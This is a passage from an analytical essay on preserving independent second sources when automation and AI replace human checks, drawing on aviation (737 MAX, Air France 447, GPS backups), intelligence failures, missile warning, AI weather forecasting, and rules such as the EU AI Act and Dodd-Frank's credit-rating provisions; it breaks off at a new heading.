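In its safety analysis, Boeing had in effect treated the pilots as the second source. It assumed that they would recognise an unwanted push from MCAS within a few seconds and counteract it, so it rated the fault as less than catastrophic, which made a single sensor acceptable. Yet Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The false reading also set off several other warnings, which made the real cause harder for the pilots to find.

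After an 18-month investigation, the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had faced "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo. That aircraft was more fuel-efficient and was already winning orders when Boeing launched the MAX in 2011. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Another engineer later complained that cost and the possible effect on training had led managers to turn down a system that calculates airspeed from other instruments and can expose a faulty sensor.

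This is good evidence that competition discouraged extra checks, but weaker evidence that it explains why MCAS read only one vane. Reading the second vane would have added almost nothing to the price of an aircraft. Competitive pressure probably worked less directly, by making people reluctant to reopen a design if that might lead to delay or new training requirements. Misjudgement also played a part, because Boeing didn't properly reassess the risk when MCAS became more powerful during development. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary was less critical than the House, and concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established procedures.

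### Three identical probes on Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 measured its speed with three probes, and its computers compared the readings and rejected any that disagreed. All three probes were the same model from the same manufacturer. At high altitude, the aircraft flew through ice crystals that blocked the probes at about the same time. This was a common-cause failure, and comparing the three readings could not have recovered the correct speed.

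The computers detected that the readings no longer made sense. The autopilot switched off, leaving the two co-pilots to fly while the captain was on a scheduled rest. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. One co-pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Neither man recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off and didn't recognise it either. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the first false reading.

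France's accident investigation bureau found in 2012 that the crew had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They still had good readings of attitude, altitude and engine power, and a pilot who sets a known attitude and power can fly safely for a while without knowing the speed. The crew therefore had a usable second source but had hardly practised using it. Singh and colleagues' model of fading skills describes much the same danger for workers who must take over from an AI that rarely fails.

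The crash is also a reason to expect less from a second pilot. Two people were in the cockpit throughout, and each could have corrected the other. But they were looking at the same confusing displays and had the same gap in their training, so neither was a very independent check on the other.

Later in 2009 EASA ordered airlines to fit probes from a different manufacturer in at least two of the three positions on this type of aircraft. Air France had already begun to replace its probes after earlier icing incidents, and had received the first new ones days before the crash.

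### Thinning out the radio beacons

Airliners once crossed the United States by flying from one radio beacon to the next. The most common kind, the VOR, transmits a signal that lets an aircraft work out its direction from the beacon. Satellite navigation is more accurate and lets aircraft fly straight to their destination, so the beacons have become a second source. The continental United States had 957 federal VORs in November 2015, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's page *VOR Minimum Operational Network*. An early report in Flying magazine said that more than 95 per cent were past their economic life and that replacing them would cost $1 billion, about $1 million each.

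The FAA decided to keep a smaller network of beacons in case the Global Positioning System (GPS) failed. According to the FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)*, an aircraft that loses GPS should be able to fly from beacon to beacon at 5,000 feet or more above the ground, and should always have an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land on instruments without GPS. The FAA published its criteria in *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), after considering 330 public comments. It kept extra beacons for the western mountains, ocean arrivals and the armed forces, but otherwise aimed to meet the criteria with as few as possible.

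This is a sensible way to run a cheaper backup, which only has to get everyone down safely, not match GPS. But in a network with the fewest possible beacons, the failure of one could leave a gap in coverage.

By April 2026 the FAA had shut 215 of the 303 beacons it planned to shut, according to *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026), a briefing by the manager of its navigation programmes. Nine months earlier it had shut 200, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS disruption* (2025). But the agency was about to end the shutdown programme early, in July 2026, because of "funding constraints and agency prioritization". Shutting a beacon costs money because the FAA must study who uses it, ask for comments and rewrite every route and landing procedure that relies on it. The lack of money therefore left more beacons running than the FAA had planned.

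The same briefing also gives reasons to worry about the backup. Most VORs and related beacons are more than 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable". The programme to thin the network never included money to maintain the rest. The FAA has no contract for buying new VORs and can't afford to replace all of the remaining 700 or so. Its options include repairing beacons with parts from closed ones, modernising selected components and buying some commercial replacements. Two suppliers had suitable products in 2025, though possibly neither meets the full specification.

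The channel also depends on receivers in the aircraft. AOPA says the FAA has no plans to require a VOR receiver in private aircraft that can navigate on instruments with an approved satellite receiver. A pilot without a VOR receiver would get no benefit from the network in an emergency, even if every beacon worked.

Airliners have a better alternative. Lawrence describes a plan to add about 123 transmitters that let suitably equipped aircraft calculate their position from their distances to several ground stations. The high-altitude part should be complete in 2027 and the part around busy airports in 2035. The FAA is funding a modern backup for airlines while the older one, which small aircraft need most, wears out. That choice is defensible if the agency can't pay for both, because airliners carry far more people.

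### Jamming, storms and the loss of Loran

A backup for GPS is becoming more valuable as interference spreads. GPS signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position (spoofing). The International Air Transport Association counted 220 per cent more losses of GPS signal on airliners in 2024 than in 2021. Countries around the Baltic reported that interference affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. Most interference occurs near wars, but an unauthorised transmitter also disrupted GPS around Denver for more than 30 hours in January 2022.

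Spoofing is the more serious threat to an information channel because it may not set off an alarm. Rutten and colleagues cite a false GPS position as a fault that is very hard to detect, since the reading looks normal and the crew must be alert enough to doubt it. Most aircraft also broadcast their GPS position to air traffic controllers, so one spoofing transmitter can mislead both the pilot and the controller. The FAA is keeping its radars partly for this reason.

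Natural events can have a similar effect. Lawrence reports that in January 2026 a disturbance in the upper atmosphere shut down the satellite service that guides American aircraft down to a runway, and that the outage covered the whole service area for an extended period. Less precise satellite approaches still worked. The United States has 4,985 published approaches that use this service and 1,290 basic ones that use radio transmitters beside the runway. The FAA is keeping the transmitters at airports with commercial flights, but it has initial approval for funding from 2028 to start removing some at smaller airports.

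The United States once had another backup, Loran, that was far harder to jam. Its powerful ground transmitters, built mainly for ships, let users work out their position from differences in the arrival times of signals. By the 2000s engineers had designed an improved version, eLoran, which could also supply the precise time signals that telephone networks and power grids take from GPS. An expert panel commissioned by the government unanimously recommended completing eLoran as the national backup. The administration instead called Loran obsolete, estimated that closing it would save $190 million over five years, and switched off the American signals in February 2010.

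Few people still used Loran, so its everyday value was low. Budget officials could see its annual cost but not the loss it might one day prevent, and no rival system forced this decision. In 2018 Congress ordered a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, on the condition that Congress funded it, but the deadline passed without one.

Other countries have changed course. Britain ended its eLoran service at the end of 2015, after its neighbours shut down the transmitters it needed for positioning. In November 2025 the British government announced £155 million to protect against satellite navigation failures, including £71 million for eLoran. South Korea had already started building a system after repeated jamming by North Korea. These governments are paying to recreate something they or their allies once had, and the cost includes new receivers for users who threw the old ones away.

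### Competition, permission and upkeep

Competition had its clearest effect on the 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer judge how much checking a system needed. It had less influence on the number of pilots, because a single rule sets that for every airline. The beacons and Loran had no competitor, but the government neglected them anyway. The erosion argument is therefore incomplete, because an organisation with no rivals can still underfund a source it hopes never to use.

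The cases also suggest that a duplicate check is safer to remove when its replacement has its own data. Losing the navigator and the flight engineer did little visible harm because airlines had such replacements, and in the engineer's case two people remained to check each other. Loran had no comparable replacement, and neither does the second pilot yet. A regulator can require a second source until a good replacement arrives. But funding a beacon's repair is a separate decision from permitting its removal, and the FAA has spent a decade on removal decisions without settling how to pay for repairs.

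## How governments treat independent sources in intelligence, attack warning and weather

A state has better reasons than a firm to keep a second source, because its own citizens suffer when its analysis is wrong and it doesn't risk losing them to a cheaper competitor. The decay of the GPS backups shows that these reasons aren't always enough. Intelligence, missile warning and weather forecasting are a fairer test, because governments use them every day and have paid for overlapping sources in all three.

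### The dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. INR has a few hundred staff and no spies or satellites of its own.

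The main evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. INR accepted the department's technical judgement and added its own reasons, including the very large number of tubes Iraq wanted and how little it had done to hide the purchases. INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

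President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to explain what had gone wrong. According to its *Case Study* of Iraq, investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The agencies had already withdrawn the reports of a uranium deal with Niger because they were based on forged documents.

INR was less wrong than the other agencies, but it still believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities. The published parts of the estimate also contain no INR objection to the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of the reports about African uranium.

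We would expect this mixed record from a source with separate analysts but shared raw data. INR could examine the argument about the tubes and see that it was weak, but it had much less chance of discovering that an informant had invented his story. That informant, code-named Curveball, was the source of nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. So a human-run channel can itself be corrupted, and adding more analysts who read its reports doesn't help much.

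The WMD Commission found that the CIA kept telling policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but also told them that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". On that view, evidence that the tubes were for rockets was evidence of Iraqi deception, so almost nothing could have shown that the CIA was wrong.

The number of agencies on the CIA's side also made its case look stronger than it was. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite imagery both supported its view of the tubes, though neither specialised in centrifuges or rockets. An army intelligence centre that specialised in conventional weapons wrongly judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

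The public saw little of the disagreement before the war. A comparison by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version of the estimate left out INR's dissent and instead used phrases such as "most analysts assess". Members of Congress could read the classified version, but they had little time. One interviewee told PBS that the agencies should have prepared the estimate in 2001, not two weeks before the vote on the war. Senator Bob Graham read the classified version in full and said it led him to vote against the war.

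Even if everyone had believed INR, the chemical and biological parts of the case for war would have remained. The Bush administration may also have already decided to go to war. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, but it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used those judgements.

International inspectors, who had facts of their own, fared no better. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 and also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic.

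INR's reputation improved after this episode, but that didn't protect its staff. In *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, Abramson (2026) says the State Department dismissed six of his INR colleagues in July 2025, five of them senior analysts with an average of 15 years' experience. One was the bureau's only analyst of Russia's relations with the United States. INR is too small to give two people the same subject, so losing one analyst can remove the government's second source on that subject. Abramson resigned soon afterwards and writes for a group that strongly opposes the administration, but Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs* also reports the dismissals. It cites the New York Times, which attributed them to the merger of two offices. The bureau kept several others who worked on Russia and Ukraine.

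### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel had been watching Gaza mainly through intercepted communications, drones and the barrier. The barrier, finished in 2021, cost more than $1 billion and had cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely controlled guns.

Other channels had already closed or weakened. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stopped listening to the handheld radios of Hamas fighters about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. Israeli media have reported that military intelligence also scaled back Hatzav, a unit that followed Arabic-language broadcasts, newspapers and social media. Informants had become harder to recruit since Israel withdrew its soldiers and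 settlers from Gaza in 2005, a difficulty that Shin Bet, the domestic security service, mentioned in the summary of its own inquiry in March 2025.

Other channels did produce warnings, but commanders didn't believe them. More than a year before Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, Israel obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which Israeli officials called "Jericho Wall". It described a barrage of rockets, drones that would knock out the cameras and automated guns, and large numbers of gunmen crossing the barrier. Officers decided the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. According to the New York Times, a colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative".

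The border observers, most of them young women doing military service, watched the barrier's cameras. Survivors and relatives told the BBC and Israeli newspapers that the observers had reported for months that Hamas was rehearsing raids and studying the fence, but that their superiors took little notice. Hamas killed 15 observers at the Nahal Oz base and abducted seven.

| Source | What happened before the attack | Lost or disbelieved |
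|---|---|---|
| Handheld radios | Unit 8200 stopped listening | Lost |
| Open-source monitoring (Hatzav) | Military intelligence reduced it | Largely lost |
| Informants in Gaza | Recruitment became harder after 2005 | Weakened |
| Captured attack plan | Officers judged it unrealistic | Disbelieved |
| Unit 8200 analyst | A colonel rejected the warning | Disbelieved |
| Border observers | Superiors took little notice | Disbelieved |

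The military's inquiries, published in February 2025, mostly blamed the belief that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a large war. If that is right, the same officers might have dismissed a transcript of the radio traffic, as they had other warnings. Hamas also encouraged the belief, and may have staged some of the intercepted conversations in which its members seemed keen to avoid a war.

But the lost channels could have made the others more believable. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and each warning is five times as likely to arrive when an attack is coming as when one isn't. One warning raises the chance to about 5 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. Two independent warnings raise it to 20 per cent, and three to 56 per cent. Somebody has to combine the warnings, though, because an officer who judges each one separately will reject all three.

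The observers also relied on the barrier's cameras and communications, so they were less independent of the technology than they seemed. Hamas disabled much of that equipment in the first minutes of the attack, and the army lost its view of the border from both the sensors and the observers.

People disagree about how much enthusiasm for AI contributed. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 at the time, had written a book in 2021 about combining human and machine intelligence. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that two former senior military leaders thought the intense focus on AI had helped Hamas achieve surprise, partly because analysts found it harder to take warnings to senior commanders. These critics were speaking after a disaster, and the official inquiries gave much more weight to the mistaken belief about Hamas. Unit 8200 dropped its radio monitoring because it had limited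 staff and thought they could be more useful elsewhere, apparently not to keep up with a rival. A monopoly can make the same decision, as the American government did with Loran.

### Confirming a missile attack

Missile warning is the clearest case of a state keeping two channels. The United States looks for evidence from two physically different kinds of sensor before it judges that an attack is real, a practice the armed forces call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch. Minutes later, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile or its warheads as they rise above the horizon. Officers compare the two and tell the country's leaders how confident they are.

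Satellites and radar are useful together because different things cause false alarms in each. In October 1960, before the satellites existed, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer classified them as missiles. An infrared satellite would not have raised that false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look like a launch to a satellite but doesn't affect radar.

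A rough calculation shows how much this helps. If two kinds of sensor each produced one convincing ten-minute false alarm a year, and the false alarms were independent, they would overlap about once in 26,000 years.

Sources also have to be independent of the computers that display the warnings. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters and other American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and the alarm ended after about six minutes. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms, and officers again found that the sensors had detected no missiles. With only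 the combined display, they would have had nothing to check it against.

The Soviet Union had a similar experience in September 1983, when its satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before the ground radars could have seen anything. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. The radars then detected nothing, but Petrov had already decided, and a second sensor is most useful to someone who is willing to wait for it. Investigators later blamed the satellites' error on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

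Waiting is dangerous in attack warning. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less. Yet the practice of waiting for a second source survived the Cold War for several reasons, which suggests that waiting does not always put a state at a disadvantage.

The main one is that a mistake could destroy the country that made it. A government that launches missiles at a nuclear power because of a false alarm should expect a real attack in return, so it can't pass the loss on to outsiders as the mortgage banks did. Waiting is also less dangerous than it seems. American submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later, so the country could still respond after a few minutes' delay. In the earlier example of two rival states, both kept their second source if the advantage of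 speed was small enough, and the submarines reduce that advantage.

The land-based missiles create the opposite incentive, because an attack could destroy them before they leave their silos. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, has argued for scrapping them partly because they could push a president to launch on a false warning. Two kinds of sensor reduce that danger but don't remove it.

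Satellites and radars also do more than check each other. Satellites show where a missile came from, while radar measures its path more precisely and tracks objects in orbit between alarms. A government that cut either one to save money would lose these abilities as well as the check. The radars could still become less useful as a check if more missiles fly low enough to stay below the horizon for most of their flight, as hypersonic gliders can. Infrared satellites can follow such weapons for longer, but two sets of infrared satellites would share more weaknesses than a satellite and a radar.

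### Intelligence reports written by AI

American intelligence agencies now use AI for some of the work analysts used to do. In April 2026 the CIA disclosed its first report written without human involvement, an early step in a larger plan. Deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI "co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reports. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) adds that these co-workers will compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that people would still make the important decisions, but he also expected officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

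Most of the CIA's announced plans for AI concern what Martin's article on delegation calls sense-making, not recruiting sources, photographing missiles or intercepting messages. If that remains true, someone will still be able to reread a human source's report when the AI's summary looks doubtful.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, has gone further by labelling products that no person has touched, some of which reach the president. Its director, Frank Whitworth, described the label in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, it also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. The label is useful because a reader who knows that nobody has looked at an image can ask someone to do so. Whitworth said people still needed to double-check the AI on targeting, warning and the safety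 of navigation.

That double-check may be less independent than it sounds. Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision processes images before analysts study them and helps analysts know which ones to look at, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The agency then feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI. If the software never selects pictures of a new kind of launcher, analysts may never mark one, and the AI won't learn to recognise it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a similar arrangement at the National Security Agency, where software translates and sorts millions of intercepted communications so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant ones. The agencies have good reason to do this, because nobody could read all that material. As with AI summaries,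 analysts could check the software better by opening a random sample of what it had rejected.

Officials disagree about how much checking people should do. Mesch (2025) reports in *NRO deputy* that the deputy head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, said the days of humans in the loop "are over". The office expects far more satellites and data than people can handle. Ellis wants the CIA to buy AI from several companies so that no single one can restrict how the agency uses it, but the companies' models may still share many errors.

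The agencies have also lost people, though no public evidence shows that they cut human collection or analysis because AI could replace it. The Express Tribune's *CIA to lose 1,000+ jobs as Trump pushes to shrink intelligence workforce* (May 2025) cited a Washington Post report that the CIA would cut about 1,200 posts over several years, mainly by hiring fewer people and not replacing those who left. Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) quotes an author who puts the agency's staff at about 20,000, which would make the cut roughly 6 per cent. The former officials in that report blame President Trump's distrust of the agencies and a shift of priorities away from terrorism. Before John Ratcliffe became the CIA's director, he told senators that he wanted more human intelligence collection as well as more AI, according to ABC News' *CIA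 offers buyouts to staffers*.

AI could still make such cuts permanent. An agency that loses analysts for political reasons may find that its AI produces enough reports without them, and then never hire replacements. Nobody would have decided to replace people with AI, and the budget records would look much the same as they do now. A better sign would be whether the posts return when an administration wants a larger CIA.

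### AI and physics-based weather forecasts

Weather services still run their older, physics-based models alongside AI models that often outperform them. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change. An AI model learns from decades of weather records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Once trained, it can produce a forecast with a tiny fraction of the computing that a physics-based model needs.

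The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI model operationally in February 2025. The centre said the model outperformed its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July 2025 it added an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts started from slightly different conditions to show the range of likely outcomes, and again reported gains of up to 20 per cent. Both figures are the best results among many measures, so the typical gain is smaller.

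The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with an AI model adapted from Google DeepMind's GraphCast. It needed 0.3 per cent of the computing power used by NOAA's main physics-based model. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better at longer ranges, but its first version was worse at predicting their strength. NOAA's AI ensemble could forecast 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the older ensemble with the same accuracy.

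NOAA also combined 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, and found that the mixture beat either set on most measures. This is direct evidence that averaging in a second source can help even when that source is less accurate overall. Some of the improvement may come from having 62 forecasts instead of 31, so a comparison with 62 AI forecasts would be more convincing. The gain also may not last, because by the earlier formula, if the AI's errors are 20 per cent smaller than the physics-based model's, averaging stops helping once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.8.

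Weather services have a great advantage over intelligence agencies because they can find out when that happens. They learn every day what the weather was at thousands of places, so they can measure both models' errors and adjust the weights. A flood agency might need decades to collect as much evidence.

The physics-based models are also valuable for weather that has never happened before. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI model on past weather with all hurricanes of category 3 or above removed. The model then forecast that the strongest storms would be much weaker than they were. It did better when its training included strong storms from another ocean, so AI can transfer what it has learned between regions. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted these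 extremes better than the AI models, which often did better on ordinary days. Newer AI models may have narrowed this gap. Comparing only average scores would have hidden it, even though bad forecasts do the most harm during extreme weather.

The two kinds of model are less independent than their different methods suggest. ECMWF starts both from the same estimate of the current weather, called an analysis. The centre makes this analysis by correcting a short physics-based forecast with tens of millions of observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, ground stations and balloons. A faulty batch of satellite readings that got through the centre's quality checks could therefore distort both forecasts.

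The AI also learned from the older model. ECMWF trained it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1940 that the centre made by combining past observations with a physics-based model from 2016. Where there were few observations, ERA5 depends heavily on that model, so the AI may have learned that model's mistakes. A weather service that switched off its physics-based system today would lose the starting point for its AI forecasts and the check on them. Forecasters know about this dependence, but lenders before 2008 didn't realise that their default models similarly relied on loan officers, whose work wasn't among the models' inputs.

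This gives weather services a practical reason, unrelated to rare failures, to keep the older models. The services also face little pressure to drop these models, since they share observations with one another and gain almost nothing if a foreign service's forecast arrives late. Private companies sell AI forecasts, but many of these also start from the public analyses.

Governments have been less careful with weather observations. In March 2025 the US National Weather Service suspended balloon launches at two sites and halved them at six others because it was short of staff after the administration cut its workforce. AI wasn't the reason for these cuts either. A few missing balloons may make little difference on most days, but both kinds of model lose the same data.

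Researchers are now trying to remove the AI's dependence on physics-based models. ECMWF is developing a system that learns to predict future observations directly from past ones, without an analysis or ERA5. If it works well, it would be a more independent source than the present AI, because it couldn't inherit the physics-based model's mistakes. Weather services would also no longer have a practical need to run the physics-based model, and would have to decide whether to pay for it mainly as a check.

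## What keeps a second source alive: rules, liability, customers and public money

A government can order a firm to keep its inspectors, but it can't easily stop them from signing whatever the AI reports. Anything meant to preserve a second source therefore has to keep the channel running and keep its judgement independent. The first is much easier for regulators to enforce, because they can count inspectors but can't observe how those inspectors reach their conclusions.

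### Two people for every face match

The European Union's AI Act is unusually explicit in requiring people to double-check a machine. Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

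The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of the technology, so this exception could greatly weaken the rule. Nobody has to comply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date from August 2026 because technical standards and national arrangements for applying the Act were late.

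Even where the rule applies, it does more to keep two people in the process than to make them think. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the checks shouldn't cause unnecessary delay and that automatic log entries may be enough to record them. Such a log could show when each person confirmed a match, but not whether either had looked at the face.

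Suppose each of the two people, working alone, would catch 70 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, 9 per cent of false matches get past both. If the second copies the first, 30 per cent get through. If both trust the software, all of them do, and the log would look the same in all three cases.

Both people also start from the software's answer, and usually from the same picture, so they do badly on the raw-data test. A shop could improve on this cheaply by showing the second person several similar faces without revealing which one the software chose, or by asking the customer for identification. The rule requires neither, and it doesn't address cases where the software fails to recognise someone, because those produce no match to verify.

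For other high-risk AI, Article 14 requires only that people can understand, override and stop the system, and that they know about the tendency to trust it too much. It doesn't require a second source in addition to this supervision. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

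### Rules against relying on credit ratings

After the financial crisis, lawmakers tried to make investors assess credit risk for themselves. Many American regulations had required banks and funds to consult credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove every reference to these ratings from their rules and substitute another standard of creditworthiness.

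*Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* (Mollengarden, 2018) argues that regulators mostly obeyed the letter of this requirement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took until 2015 to finish rewriting its rule for money market funds. It replaced minimum ratings with general factors, such as the issuer's financial condition and the strength of its industry, which a typical rating report already covers. While drafting the rule, the SEC observed that funds would in practice still need to watch for downgrades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, told banks that a borrower has adequate capacity to repay if the risk of default is low and full repayment is likely, which doesn't help a bank judge either. It also let banks keep using ratings as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, according to Euromoney's *Regulators move in on hardwiring*.

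Mollengarden thinks the vague new standards may even have increased reliance on ratings. That is plausible, because a fund manager who has to justify an investment to a regulator will find a rating more useful than a personal opinion. The SEC was still replacing references to ratings in June 2023, when it switched to credit risk models in one of its rules against market manipulation, as then-commissioner Lizarraga (2023) explained. That rule governs issuers and underwriters while they are selling securities, so the change didn't require investors to form their own judgements.

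Since 2013 the EU has required banks, insurers and funds to make their own assessments of credit risk and not to rely solely or mechanically on ratings. An issuer that wants a rating for a security built from a pool of loans must also hire at least two agencies. But under *Regulation (EU) 2017/2401* (2017), banks use external ratings to calculate how much capital to hold against some of these securities when other methods aren't available.

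Funds' use of ratings has grown since the crisis. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, searched the mandates of bond funds, which set out what their managers may buy. The share that referred to ratings rose from 90.0 per cent in 2010 to 94.4 per cent in 2020 in the United States, and from 46.8 per cent in 2012 to 65.8 per cent in 2021 in Europe. Managers kept closely to limits based on ratings. In funds restricted to investment-grade corporate bonds, 96 per cent of the bonds had that grade.

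Baghai and colleagues suggest several reasons why investors kept relying on credit ratings. Ratings of ordinary company and government bonds had held up much better than ratings of mortgage securities, so investors may have seen no need to abandon them. Ratings may also have become a convention that is hard to leave. Finally, competition may have spread reliance on this one shared source, since a fund that restricts its manager with a familiar measure may find it easier to attract money.

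These figures show that removing ratings from regulations didn't remove them from private contracts. They don't measure how much independent analysis investors do, because a manager who may buy only investment-grade bonds can still research each one.

More direct evidence about hiring two agencies is discouraging. Many securities built from pools of debt had two ratings before the crisis. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang found in 2013 that top-rated pieces of these securities defaulted more often if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. Each agency had raised ratings beyond what its own model supported when its competitor was more lenient. The second agency read much the same files and was paid by the same issuer, so its rating met the requirement for a second opinion but was not independent.

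### Challenging a bank's models

American bank regulators describe a genuine second judgement better than either of these laws does. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other agencies also adopted, calls it "effective challenge", in which experts critically analyse a model and get the bank to change it where necessary. They need enough expertise to find the model's faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the changes made. Clayton's underwriters, who reread mortgage files before 2008, had the expertise and independence but not the standing, so banks could accept loans the underwriters had rejected.

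The guidance also advises banks to consider whether several models share assumptions, data or methods that could make them all fail. It recommends comparing each model's output with what later happened, which gives a challenger new facts to use.

But the guidance does little to ensure that the challengers exist. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act if the bank breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the 2011 version had no size threshold, according to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy. Sparing a small bank with a few simple models the cost of a validation team can be fairly defended. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents at banks of every size because they are new and changing quickly, which is harder to defend. The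 agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of such systems "in the near future", as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted. For now, banks have more detailed official advice on challenging a conventional default model than on challenging an AI agent that drafts credit reports.

### When a rule binds only some rivals

When a mandate covers every competitor, none can gain an advantage by dropping a check, as with the two-pilot rule for airlines. A narrower mandate can shift business to firms that don't have to comply. In 2013 American regulators issued guidance to discourage banks from making risky loans to heavily indebted companies. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that the large, closely supervised banks eventually cut this lending, and that lenders outside the guidance took up much of the business. Those lenders also borrowed more from banks, so some of the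 risk may have returned to the banks. The guidance concerned loans, not second sources, but a costly duty to employ inspectors could also shift business to firms exempt from it.

The AI Act may create a gap of this kind. The 2026 amendments exempt high-risk systems in use before the new start date unless their designs later change significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A stadium that installs face recognition in November 2027 might therefore run it for years without the two verifiers, while a rival that installs the same software in January 2028 has to pay for them. Operators of exempt systems would also have a reason to delay improvements that counted as significant changes.

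Lawmakers can close some gaps by making the duty depend on where people use the result. The AI Act does this in part, since it can apply to a company outside the EU if organisations use its system's output inside the EU. Rival states have no equivalent for military intelligence, because neither can impose a rule on the other or easily inspect the other's analysts.

### Making firms bear the loss

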